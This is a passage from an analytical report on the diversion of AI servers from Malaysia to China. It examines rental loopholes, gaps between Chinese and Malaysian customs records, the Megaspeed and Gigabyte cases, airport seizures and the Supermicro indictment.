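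American demand can fill part of the gap. *CSPs expand Malaysia AI server hubs as Southeast Asia grows* (Lee, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Google were already driving the next wave of AI capacity in Malaysia in September. Both qualify for the exemption on shipments. *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Aolani, a cloud company founded in Singapore, signed letters of intent in October for 500 megawatts in Malaysia, on top of about 80 already committed. Unless Aolani has an American parent, its suppliers will need licences for the chips whoever its customers are. The 500 megawatts would also be easier to abandon than if they were under contract.

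The February 2027 deadline also affects the search for missing hardware, because a cloud company that loses its Chinese customers can rent its servers to someone else or sell them abroad. Some machines that have run in Johor for two years could therefore appear in Malaysia's exports in 2027, and smugglers would find more used servers for sale.

### Whether renting defeats the purpose of the controls

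The case for restricting rental is that the controls exist to limit the computing power Chinese companies can use for advanced AI, and a company gets the same computing power from an H100 in Johor as from one in Shenzhen. BIS (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions. The Chinese engineers who reportedly carried their data to Malaysia planned to go home with finished models, which they could keep using even if the servers were later switched off.

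One argument for letting Chinese companies rent servers in Malaysia is that the hardware stays within reach, whereas the US government permanently loses control of a GPU once it is in Shenzhen. A GPU in Johor depends on a landlord and a power contract, and an inspector can read its serial number. Malaysian officials have visited data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant, though the trade ministry told Teoh that such visits are routine monitoring and do not clear anyone. On 24 November the US put Speedmatrix on its Entity List, and Malaysia's investment authority was told to warn data centres against dealing with the listed companies. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) reports that DayOne had cut ties with Speedmatrix by 3 December. No one could have cut off access to a smuggled server this way. Shutting the rental market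 might also push Chinese buyers towards smugglers, who charge several times the US price and don't require a licence.

The DayOne episode supports both sides of the argument about renting. The landlord acted within ten days of the US naming the tenant, but Singapore had been investigating Megaspeed since 2025, and a large training run takes weeks or months. Being able to cut the power is useful only if someone knows who is using the machine before the work is finished. Malaysia was poorly placed to know because there was no duty to disclose end users. The argument for renting would be considerably stronger if end users were disclosed to a regulator, along with readings of each tenant's power use. Without that disclosure, it depends on inspections, which can confirm that a server is present but reveal little about who is using it.

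### How the definition changes the count

Suppose Malaysia imports 1,000 servers. Companies lawfully export 200, and smugglers send 100 to China. The other 700 stay in Johor, where Chinese companies rent 300 of them from a Malaysian cloud company and own another 50 through a subsidiary whose supplier never got the required licence.

| What counts as diversion | Servers |
|---|---|
| Hardware smuggled into China | 100 |
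| Hardware supplied without a required licence, under the rules before November 2026 | 150 |
| Hardware that Chinese companies use, wherever it is | 450 |

Malaysia's ministry is asking customs whether chips "have since been re-exported", so it is looking for the 100 re-exported servers. An American official who worries about Chinese AI models cares about the 450. The ministry and the official could agree on where every server is and still report figures that differ by a factor of more than four. If suppliers shipped the same servers to the same places today, knew about the rental and had no licence for it, the middle count would also rise to 450.

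The definition of "diversion" could change the estimate by several billion dollars. Between $6.6 billion and $15 billion of 2025's imports could have been running in Malaysian data centres by March 2026. If Chinese companies used half of that hardware, $3.3 billion to $7.5 billion of it counts as diversion under the broadest definition and none under the narrowest. The balance of imports uses the narrowest definition because servers running in Malaysia are accounted for.

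How many servers were used legally in past years is less settled than the advisory opinions suggest. Morrison Foerster says the new rule makes "contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres that Chinese companies used remotely. If BIS acts on those assertions and the courts agree, some servers that have been treated as lawfully rented would count as violations, even though they are still in Johor.

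## What Chinese and Malaysian customs records say about onward shipments

China's import statistics exclude servers that Alibaba rents in Johor but may well include servers smuggled into Shenzhen by air. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz considers this gap consistent with smuggling in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis for Epoch AI. Some of the gap is probably diverted hardware, but lawful trade could also account for much of it, particularly goods that reached China through a third place or that the two countries recorded under different codes.

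### Two records of one shipment

When a server goes from Malaysia to China, the exporter should declare it in Malaysia and the importer should declare it in China. Comparing the two totals gives the mirror gap:

**mirror gap = China's recorded imports from Malaysia − Malaysia's recorded exports to China**

Suppose that in one year China records 100 servers from Malaysia, and Malaysia records 40 servers going to China. The gap is 60, and it could arise like this:

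| What happened | Servers | In Malaysia's server exports to China? | In China's server imports from Malaysia? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides declared an ordinary sale correctly | 40 | Yes | Yes |
| A Malaysian factory sold to a dealer in Singapore, who sold to China | 25 | No, Malaysia recorded exports to Singapore | Yes |
| The exporter declared computer parts | 15 | No, Malaysia recorded parts | Yes |
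| Smugglers lied in Malaysia but not in China | 20 | No | Yes |
| Smugglers lied in both countries | 10 | No | No |

In this example, smugglers moved 30 servers. The mirror gap includes 20 of them and 40 servers that were not smuggled. The other ten smuggled servers do not appear in either country's figures. A mirror gap can therefore overstate or understate smuggling, and it is most useful when other records can rule out the lawful explanations.

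### The gap in 2024 and 2025

The actual gap between China's and Malaysia's figures is $3.2 billion, with China's more than six times Malaysia's. Taiwan shipped Malaysia between $14.6 billion and $24.2 billion of server hardware over the same two years, so there was more than enough hardware in Malaysia to supply the difference.

Juniewicz's title rightly uses "consistent with" rather than the stronger "evidence of", because a customs total doesn't show who bought the servers, whether they were AI servers or ordinary ones, or whether the seller had a US licence.

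The gap is still useful because most smuggling estimates rely on a different kind of evidence. For its worldwide estimate, Epoch AI drew its evidence on diversion mainly from public indictments and press reports, which depend on someone getting caught or talking. Trade totals can include shipments that no investigator noticed.

### How many GPUs $3.2 billion would buy

Juniewicz's headline figure is more than $3 billion. The table converts the gap into GPUs by dividing it by the price of a server and multiplying by eight, which assumes that the whole gap consists of complete eight-GPU servers.

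| Declared price of one server | Servers | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | 12,800 | 102,000 |
| $300,000 | 10,700 | 85,000 |
| $400,000 | 8,000 | 64,000 |
| $600,000 | 5,300 | 43,000 |

A larger figure of about 150,000 H100s also circulates. Dividing $3.2 billion by that number gives $21,300 per GPU, or $171,000 for an eight-GPU server, which is low for a complete H100 machine. The figure would make more sense as H100-equivalents. Epoch AI counts one B200 as roughly 2.5 H100s, so an eight-GPU B200 server counts as about 20. If such a server cost $430,000, $3.2 billion would buy 150,000 H100-equivalents but only about 60,000 physical chips.

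Low declared values would also bring the count closer to 150,000. Malaysian customs seized 72 servers in June 2026 and valued them at about $13 million, or $181,000 each, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026). At that value, with eight GPUs per server, the gap would correspond to 142,000 GPUs.

High declared values, by contrast, reduce the estimated number of GPUs. Chinese buyers pay well above the US price, and an importer is supposed to declare what it paid the foreign seller. If the seller outside China takes the markup, an H100 server that costs $300,000 in the US might enter Chinese records at $600,000, and the gap would contain only 43,000 GPUs. If a reseller inside China takes the markup, the declared value stays low. For H100 servers at ordinary prices, a sensible range is 64,000 to 102,000 GPUs, or 10% to 15% of Epoch AI's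 central estimate for all smuggling by the end of 2025.

### Why a smuggler would tell the truth in China

If the servers were smuggled, the same people, or at least business partners, hid them from Malaysian customs and then declared them to Chinese customs. This could make sense because the US controls bind the seller and anyone who re-exports the servers, but they are not Chinese law. A Chinese importer had little to fear from its own customs service as long as it paid its taxes.

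Those taxes are modest. China charges no tariff on most computers, under an international agreement on information technology. It charges 13% value-added tax, about $39,000 on a $300,000 server, but a registered business can normally deduct that from the tax it owes on its own sales. Hiding the server would therefore risk a smuggling charge in China to avoid a tax that the buyer could mostly recover. Proper import papers also make the server easier to resell.

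Chinese sellers don't seem especially secretive. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* reports that companies advertise access to restricted Nvidia chips on their websites and in product catalogues. Such companies would probably be willing to write "server" on a customs form too, particularly since China's published totals don't name importers.

The Malaysian side is harder to explain. Malaysia did not require a permit to export these chips until July 2025, so for most of the two years exporters had no obvious Malaysian rule to evade by misdeclaring them. They still had reason to fear the United States, because a form naming the GPU and a buyer in Shenzhen would be useful to an American prosecutor. Suppliers could also cut off a customer whose purchases turned up in China.

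Some exporters named the chips anyway. AEOW/INPACT's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025), an open-source investigation, searched export trade data and found six shipments of A100 and H100 GPUs to two Chinese companies. They were worth $642,060 in total, about the price of two complete servers. That is tiny next to $3.2 billion, but if shippers sometimes declare restricted chips openly, part of Malaysia's recorded $0.6 billion could also be unlawful, and the mirror gap would not include it.

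Searches for named chips have the opposite weakness, because they miss every falsely labeled shipment. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, counted only chips named explicitly in government records and trade data over a six-month window, and says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. A mirror comparison can catch a server falsely labeled in Malaysia if the importer labels it correctly in China.

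### Servers that reach China through a third place

Under international guidelines, countries should record imports by country of origin and exports by last known destination, and China's import statistics normally follow that rule. Resale through Singapore can therefore also create a gap between Malaysian and Chinese records, even if all declarations are truthful. If a Johor factory sells ordinary servers to a Singaporean distributor, which later sells them to a company in Shanghai, Malaysia records an export to Singapore and China records an import from Malaysia.

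Malaysia's exports of computers, parts and office machines to countries other than the United States came to roughly $13 billion in 2025. If about an eighth of that trade were resold to China through other places, it would account for the mirror gap, which averages $1.6 billion a year. Much of the $13 billion consists of disk drives, printers and parts that China would not record as servers, so the resold share of the remaining exports would have to be higher.

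Adding together Malaysia's recorded server exports to China, Singapore and Hong Kong would test this. If the total is well below $3.8 billion, resale through Singapore and Hong Kong can't explain the whole gap. If the total exceeds $3.8 billion, resale could explain the gap, but confirming that would require knowing how many of those servers went on to China.

The rule on origin also weakens the smuggling explanation. Most AI servers that Malaysia imported came from Taiwan. A complete server built in Taiwan, sold to a front company in Johor and flown to Shenzhen should appear in China's statistics as an import from Taiwan. It would add to the Malaysian figure only if the importer declared Malaysia as the origin, either through carelessness or because the seller's papers listed it.

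Servers assembled in Johor from Taiwanese boards have a much better claim to Malaysian origin. If the $3.8 billion is mostly these servers, the manufacturers should have the serial numbers and the names of the first buyers. That would be a much shorter list to check than one of every server Malaysia has imported.

Some diverted hardware may therefore appear in the gap between Chinese and Taiwanese records rather than in Malaysia's mirror gap. If China recorded far more servers of Taiwanese origin than Taiwan recorded sending there, part of the excess could have passed through Malaysia.

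### Hong Kong and the airport free zone

Hong Kong keeps its own trade statistics, although US export controls treat it as part of China. A Malaysian-built server that travels through Hong Kong to Shenzhen appears in Malaysia's records as an export to Hong Kong and in China's as an import from Malaysia. Counting Malaysia's exports to Hong Kong as exports to China would close the gap between the two records. But if the server contains H100s and the seller has no licence, the shipment is still unlawful, and the diversion happens as soon as the server reaches Hong Kong.

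Mainland China's import records can understate how much hardware was diverted from Malaysia, because some goods that reach Hong Kong then leave China. WireScreen identified several Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia from warehouses in Hong Kong, and at least one said it had sourced chips in Malaysia. Servers sent from Hong Kong to Russia would count as diverted hardware but would never appear in the mainland's import figures.

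A free zone is an area, often at a port or airport, where goods can be kept without formally entering the country. A server flown into the free zone at Kuala Lumpur's airport and out again may appear in neither Malaysia's imports nor its exports. If a Chinese importer then declared that the server came from Malaysia, its full value would add to the gap between the two countries' records.

A server may be missing from Malaysian records because it passed through a free zone, but that doesn't make the shipment legal. Shipping ordinary servers to China this way can be lawful, but restricted AI servers need a US licence whether or not they enter Malaysia's statistics. The smugglers in the June 2026 case used the free zone and also declared the servers as computer parts.

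Transit also affects which onward shipments can be subtracted from Malaysia's imports. The import total relies on Taiwan's figures, so a server that Taiwan recorded as an export to Malaysia should be subtracted when it is shipped onward, even if it never left the free zone. A server that Taiwan recorded as going somewhere else, or that came from the United States, was never in those figures, and subtracting it would understate how many servers are in Malaysia's data centres.

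### Different codes, freight and ordinary servers

The mismatch between Taiwanese and American records, which comes largely from the two sides' choice of codes, gives a yardstick for the gap between Malaysia and China:

| Trade | Larger record ÷ smaller |
|---|---|
| Taiwan to US, processing units (8471.50), 2024 | 1.0 |
| Taiwan to US, other units (8471.80), 2024 | 4.7 |
| Taiwan to US, parts (8473.30), 2024 | 3.7 |
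| Taiwan to US, all three codes, 2024 | 1.1 |
| Malaysia to China, servers, 2024 and 2025 | 6.3 |

Malaysia's factor of six is the largest, but not by enough to rule out a similar cause. Adding up trade under all three codes for Malaysia and China would be the most informative check on Juniewicz's result. If Malaysian exporters declared $3 billion of "parts" that Chinese importers declared as servers, Malaysia's recorded exports of parts to China should exceed China's recorded imports of parts from Malaysia by about that amount.

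A comparison limited to complete servers would be more convincing for 2024 than for 2025, because by July 2025 the Taiwanese and American records no longer matched even for HS code 8471.50.

Even in straightforward trades, the two countries' records still differ somewhat after product codes are combined. The records of Taiwan and the United States differ by 15%, and the same percentage of China's $3.8 billion would be about $600 million. Records of smaller trades tend to be noisier, so the allowance for Malaysia should perhaps be larger, but ordinary noise of this kind would still leave most of the gap unexplained.

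Freight explains almost none of the gap. Countries usually include freight and insurance in the value of imports but not exports, so the importer's figure should be slightly higher. An eight-GPU server weighs around 130 kilograms. Even at $10 a kilogram, flying it to China would cost about $1,300, less than half a percent of its price. Even a 10% allowance, far too high for such valuable goods, would reduce the gap by only about $350 million.

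Ordinary servers can explain China's large recorded imports but not, by themselves, Malaysia's small recorded exports, because an exporter of web servers has no reason to hide them. These servers add to the gap between the two countries' records only if they also went through Singapore, were classified under a different customs code or passed through a free zone.

The same is true of servers with Nvidia's H20, a slower AI chip designed for China to stay under the 2023 limits. The H20 needed no US licence until April 2025, so some of the AI servers that China imported during the two years could have been legal. A large H20 trade through Singapore would look like smuggling in Juniewicz's comparison.

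### Does the gap appear in other goods?

If, for every product, Malaysia reports lower exports to China than China reports importing from Malaysia, the two countries probably record trade differently. A gap only in servers would be much more suspicious.

Chipmaking equipment would be a good comparison because it is also expensive, partly American and subject to US controls. *China Loads Up On US Chip Tools Via Southeast Asia* cites a *Nikkei Asia* finding that China imported $3.4 billion of this equipment from Malaysia in 2025, more than double the 2024 figure, and $5.7 billion from Singapore. American toolmakers remain an important source of these machines for China. The sums are large enough for a meaningful test, but it would also require the export figures that Malaysia and Singapore recorded.

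An even better comparison would be with a product such as disk drives, which Malaysia has long made and smugglers have no reason to hide. If China recorded six times as many Malaysian disk drives as Malaysia recorded sending there, the server gap would be much weaker evidence of smuggling. If the two records agreed to within 10% or 20%, resale through Singapore and differences in record-keeping would be much weaker explanations for the server gap.

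Malaysia imported few AI servers before 2024, so smuggled GPUs could hardly explain a similar gap in 2021 or 2022. If the gap's growth followed the arrivals from Taiwan, with a sharp rise in the spring of 2025, that would support the smuggling explanation, although Johor's factories were also expanding at the time.

### What changed after July 2025

Malaysia began requiring a permit to export high-performance American AI chips on 14 July 2025, the day the trade ministry announced the rule. Exporters also had to tell the ministry if they knew or had reasonable grounds to suspect that someone would misuse the chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025). The rule also covers chips in transit, so exporters can't avoid it by using a free zone.

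The mirror gap reportedly narrowed afterwards. The two-year totals can't show this, since the permit was in force for less than a quarter of the period, and a narrower gap could mean several things. It matters which country's figure moved:

| What smugglers or exporters did | China's server imports from Malaysia | Malaysia's server exports to China | Where else to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Fall | Little change | Higher prices for smuggled servers in China |
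| Moved to another country | Fall | Little change | China's server imports from that country |
| Changed the label used in China | Fall | Little change | China's imports of computer parts from Malaysia |
| Began declaring exports properly | Little change | Rise | Permits that Malaysia issued |

The gap might also have narrowed without the permit. Taiwanese shipments probably dipped after the rush of spring 2025, which would have left smugglers with fewer servers to send on. Monthly figures from both countries could help separate the two effects, because a fall that began in May or June could not be due to a rule announced in July.

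The permit requirement also has little direct effect on exporters who already lie about their shipments, since someone who declares a server as a computer part won't apply for an AI chip permit. It does give Malaysian officers a clear legal reason to inspect and seize shipments, which makes lying riskier, but smugglers could just as easily respond by disguising shipments better as by quitting.

The trade did not stop altogether. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that Malaysian customs linked an October 2026 seizure to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts. High prices in China during 2026 could reflect a smaller supply, rising demand for newer chips, or both. BIS evidently thought there were routes besides Malaysia, since its November 2026 rule also extended licensing to four other countries.

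The Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said that a server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai had originally gone to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai* (2026). This may be weaker evidence about the permit than it seems, because the server could have left Malaysia in 2024, before the permit was required. If it left in 2026, someone was still getting servers past Malaysian customs a year after the rule took effect.

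## Shipments traced to China and servers that could not be found

Investigators can identify individual machines from serial numbers, inventories and inspections, but not from the gap between Chinese and Malaysian customs records. Reporters and a manufacturer have used such evidence to connect one 72-GPU system in Shanghai to a customer in Malaysia. The largest case, that of the cloud company Megaspeed, involves tens of thousands of GPUs whose location nobody has publicly established.

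### How many of Megaspeed's GPUs are missing

Megaspeed buys Nvidia servers and rents them out, mostly in Malaysia, with Alibaba as a major customer. Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation, describes it as the largest buyer of Nvidia hardware in South-East Asia. Malaysian and Indonesian customs records show that Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of this hardware between its launch in 2023 and November 2025. The shipments contained 136,000 GPUs, more than half of them from the Blackwell generation. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) puts the value at $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion.

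Nvidia reportedly counted about 86,000 GPUs in its site checks. That leaves about 50,000 of the imported GPUs unaccounted for, worth $1.7 billion at Megaspeed's average price of $34,000 each. The 86,000 figure is less well supported than the import total, and Epoch AI describes the shortfall in Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres only as "tens of thousands".

The Blackwell figures offer a rough check on the gap of 50,000 GPUs. According to Cryptopolitan, Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwell GPUs when they visited the data centres. If Megaspeed had imported at least 68,000, more than 60,000 of them were somewhere else. Even if every older GPU was installed, the data centres would have held at most about 73,000 GPUs, fewer than the 86,000. Nvidia may have included some GPUs in warehouses, or "more than half" may refer to the value of the imports, in which case there were fewer Blackwells.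 The gap is therefore plausible, but the estimate could easily be wrong by 10,000 or more in either direction.

Nvidia says it has found no evidence of diversion. In mid-November 2025 it said it had confirmed on visits that the GPUs were "where they are supposed to be". A month later it said it had identified "substantially" all of the products and would visit again. If "substantially" all meant 95%, about 6,800 GPUs would still have been missing.

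### Where the missing GPUs could be

The simplest innocent explanation is that the missing hardware was in storage. An Nvidia official said the company had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but declined to say whether the number in storage matched the number missing. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) reported that US workers had found some of Megaspeed's Nvidia orders still in boxes at Sedenak Tech Park, in Johor.

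The timing of the purchases supports this explanation. Megaspeed made most of its $4.6 billion in purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when exporters were due to start complying with the AI diffusion rule. That is at least $2.3 billion, compared with the $2.74 billion of server hardware that Taiwan recorded exporting to Malaysia in April 2025. Some of Megaspeed's hardware went to Indonesia, and the purchase and shipping dates may differ, but this one company could still have been responsible for much of the record spring shipments that first drew attention to Malaysia.

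Megaspeed would also have needed time to find enough power. Fifty thousand Blackwell GPUs in eight-GPU servers would draw about 88 megawatts before cooling. Malaysiakini reports that Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, leased 18 megawatts from the landlord DayOne, enough for about 10,000 of them. Speedmatrix reportedly also used a YTL data centre, so its total capacity was larger. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* says that US officials noticed a mismatch between Megaspeed's imports and the capacity of the data centres it had disclosed. Such a mismatch would be expected whether the company had bought servers faster than it could install them or had sent them to China.

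By December 2025, though, most of the Blackwell GPUs had been in the region for more than six months. If $1.7 billion of GPUs lost a fifth of their value in a year, keeping them in boxes for that year would cost the owner $340 million, plus the lost rent.

Some of the gap could instead come from how the GPUs were counted. The import total includes Indonesia, whereas Epoch AI describes a shortfall in Malaysia. If 30,000 of the GPUs were in Indonesian data centres, they would explain more than half of the gap. Servers that entered Malaysia and later moved to Indonesia could also appear twice in the combined customs records. Megaspeed could also have lawfully resold some servers to other companies in the region, in which case they wouldn't turn up in a check of Megaspeed's own sites.

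Most of the evidence for diversion comes from Shanghai. In a 2024 investor presentation, Megaspeed wrote that the largest computing cluster of any Nvidia cloud partner was "in a specific area". Investigators then found that a Chinese company with the same branding was advertising jobs near a Shanghai site to work on restricted Nvidia GPUs. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (November 2026) reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre with links to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's founder.

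*Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, also cites Chinese central bank records. It reports that companies linked to Huang had used up to $270 million of AI computing equipment to raise financing, and that the records placed much of it at the same data centre. At $34,000 each, $270 million would buy about 8,000 GPUs, a sixth of the missing 50,000. The number would be lower at Chinese prices, or if China could lawfully buy some of the equipment. So even if all of this equipment came from Megaspeed, it would not account for most of the missing GPUs.

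### Whether Megaspeed could lawfully buy them

US investigators are also asking whether Megaspeed is in practice a Chinese company. If its ultimate parent was in China, its suppliers needed licences under the November 2023 ownership test, and Megaspeed's purchases could be unlawful even if every GPU were found in Johor.

Megaspeed's owner on paper is Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean. The company was once the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company. According to Thairath Online, a Thai news site, 7Road sold it to a British Virgin Islands entity that Huang controlled. In November 2023 that entity sold it to a shell company owned by Tan, and Nvidia appointed Megaspeed as a cloud partner four days later. Nvidia has said that Megaspeed operates entirely outside China and has no Chinese shareholders.

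Who ran the company is less clear. *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance* (Cheong, 2026) reports that Huang left Megaspeed on 10 November 2023, the day Tan became a director. But a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) describes her as chief executive when US agents interviewed her in June 2025, and Megaspeed says she left that August. The accounts can be reconciled, because a chief executive doesn't have to sit on the board, but Huang's role evidently continued after the change of directors.

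Thairath Online reports that Megaspeed held only $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023, far too little to pay for billions of dollars of servers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’*, reports that Reuters reviewed company records and found $3.6 billion of deposits from an Alibaba unit, more than three-quarters of the value of Megaspeed's known imports. The deposits could well have been for renting servers long term, which US law generally allowed at the time. But Alibaba could also have been paying for servers that it was not allowed to buy itself. Investigators would need the contracts to tell which, because they should show who owned the servers and who bore the loss if they stood idle.

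The $13.3 billion in the headline is the total value of the deals in those records. Adding it to the import figures would be misleading because deals can fall through, and the same servers can appear twice, once when Megaspeed orders them and again when a customer agrees to rent them.

### The investigations and the company's audit

The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after its monitoring detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. US agents and Singaporean officials checked the company in person that month. The Justice Department has since taken the lead in a criminal investigation, but the joint statement of November 2026 mentions no charges.

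The "no sell" list did not stop the imports. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, reports that Bloomberg found $787 million of later shipments. Nvidia's chips usually reach customers inside servers that other companies build and sell, and some of these orders may have predated the ban. Shipping records reviewed by Reuters show that Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026 from suppliers including a unit of the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte. The June 2025 checks could not have covered anything that arrived later.

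On 23 November 2026 BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List (Revell 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). The rule lists three of the seven companies, including Speedmatrix, under Malaysia, three under Singapore and one under Thailand. Suppliers now need a licence to send them anything that US export rules cover, and BIS will presume that it should refuse one.

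An Entity List entry requires much less evidence than a conviction. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), the rule's stated reason is a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion. A committee from several US departments made the decision and did not have to notify the companies in advance. The rule doesn't state that any diversion took place, or which chips might have reached the wrong users. One of the seven companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is reportedly an Alibaba subsidiary. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would use every legal means to protect its reputation.

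AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026) reports that on 13 November Malaysia's trade ministry said it was working with customs to find out whether chips imported by SpeedMatrix had left the country. In December 2025 the ministry had said there was no clear evidence of violations. Export declarations should show any servers that SpeedMatrix openly sent abroad, but they could miss servers declared as something else. Officials would do better to start with the serial numbers of the imported servers and ask the company to produce the machines.

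Singapore's investigation was also continuing at the end of October 2026. Its Ministry of Home Affairs has said police investigated Huang and found insufficient evidence of offences relating to Megaspeed.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says that verifiable evidence doesn't support the reports about it. On 12 November 2026 Tan announced that a US law firm would inventory all of the company's GPUs and verify its compliance with export controls. He said Megaspeed had already cooperated with BIS inspections.

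An audit like this could settle most of the case if the firm matched every imported serial number to a machine it had seen or to a documented sale. A total without serial numbers would be much less useful, because it couldn't show whether the GPUs in the racks were the ones Megaspeed had imported. The law firm also has to work quickly, because the servers may have to move during the count. DayOne is ending its lease, and CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that the official advice to other landlords is not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven companies.

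### A 72-GPU system in Shanghai

The Gigabyte case is far smaller than Megaspeed's but has the best physical evidence. On 27 November 2026, Bloomberg reported that a Gigabyte-made system with 72 Blackwell GPUs was in the Shanghai data centre linked to Huang. Its reporters had found the serial numbers in Chinese documents. Three days later, Gigabyte said it had traced those numbers to shipments it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025.

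This evidence is strong because it connects records from two unrelated places. Gigabyte found the serial numbers from the Chinese documents in its own shipping records, so the documents describe real machines, and whoever wrote them had access to genuine serial numbers. A Chinese document alone might be wrong or invented, for example if a company seeking a loan listed equipment it doesn't have. A photograph of the rack or an inspection would remove most of the remaining doubt about where the rack is.

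The rack's route is less certain. Gigabyte said that the equipment should not have been in Shanghai and that the company didn't know how it got there. A sale to a Malaysian customer doesn't prove that the rack entered Malaysia, since the customer could have taken delivery elsewhere. If the rack did pass through Malaysia, it must have left after the country began requiring export permits in July 2025.

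Gigabyte did not name the customer and declined to say whether Megaspeed had ever been one. It said it would stop shipments immediately if the customer had broken their agreement. It also said it believed it had sent the customer further small quantities after the rack in question. Gigabyte requires customers to promise in writing not to divert servers. It also told them not to rent computing power to Chinese-backed entities, a restriction that went beyond US law at the time. Neither American officials nor Taiwanese prosecutors had contacted the company by 30 November.

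This one system, priced at roughly $2.4 million to $6 million, is weak evidence of what share of Malaysia's imports went missing. But it shows that a supplier's written assurances and a Malaysian permit rule were not enough to keep a large, expensive and easily recognised machine out of China.

### The seizures at Kuala Lumpur airport

Malaysian customs officers found two consignments of AI servers in the airport's free zone in 2026, both by inspecting the cargo.

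| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Date of inspection | 5 June | 15 October |
| Servers | 72 | 30 |
| Customs' valuation | RM52.9 million (about $13 million) | about RM50 million ($12.2 million) |
| Value per server | about $181,000 | about $407,000 |
| Origin | Undisclosed | An unnamed Asian country |
| Intended destination | Another Asian country, unnamed | Another Asian country, unnamed |

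The October servers were worth more than twice as much each. They may have contained newer or more numerous GPUs, or the officers may have valued them differently.

The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reports that customs confiscated the June servers because re-exporting them required a permit under Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act. After each seizure, in June and October, officers called in a Malaysian company that had facilitated the shipment. They did not name the companies or any suspects, and declined to give more details during the investigation.

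The officials did not name China as the destination, though it is an obvious guess because Malaysia introduced the permits under US pressure over shipments there. Other Asian countries also buy AI servers, and customs would have had grounds to seize the servers under the permit rule wherever in Asia they were going.

The seizures are also hard to place in the balance of imports. Because the servers were in a free zone, they count toward the total only if Taiwan recorded them as exports to Malaysia, and nobody can check that without knowing where they came from. Customs stopped these 102 servers before they reached a buyer, so they are evidence of attempts. Officials attribute five attempts to the same syndicate, but the Associated Press report in Fortune doesn't make clear whether customs stopped all five.

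### The Supermicro indictment and "Company-1"

The largest alleged scheme by dollar value probably involved Thailand rather than Malaysia. In March 2026 US prosecutors announced the arrest of Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that prosecutors accuse him of leading an operation that diverted $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers to China, with a sham South-East Asian company posing as the buyer. At $300,000 per eight-GPU server, $2.5 billion would buy about 8,300 servers containing 67,000 GPUs.

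The prosecutors identify the South-East Asian buyer only as "Company-1". Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) reports that it is a Bangkok-based company with a key role in Thailand's national AI effort. Bloomberg's unnamed sources also said that Alibaba was one of several final customers for the servers.

This description does not fit well with the idea of a sham company. A business with a real role in a national AI programme could have had legitimate uses for some of the servers, so prosecutors would need to show which ones it kept and which it passed on. If it kept some, the $2.5 billion might overstate the value of the servers that reached China. But a real business would also have found it much easier than a shell company to persuade a supplier that it needed so many servers.

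Liaw has pleaded not guilty. According to Epoch AI, the Justice Department indicted several Supermicro employees, but Gerut notes that the case does not name the company or any of its other executives. Supermicro received a second subpoena from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator, in April 2026 and had an internal investigation under way in May.

Of the $2.5 billion in servers, only those that went through Malaysia count as Malaysian diversion. This excludes any server that went from Taiwan to Bangkok and then to Shenzhen. It is easy to attribute the full amount to Malaysia because Supermicro has a plant in Johor and the indictment often comes up in discussions of the country.

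### The Singapore case and smaller US prosecutions

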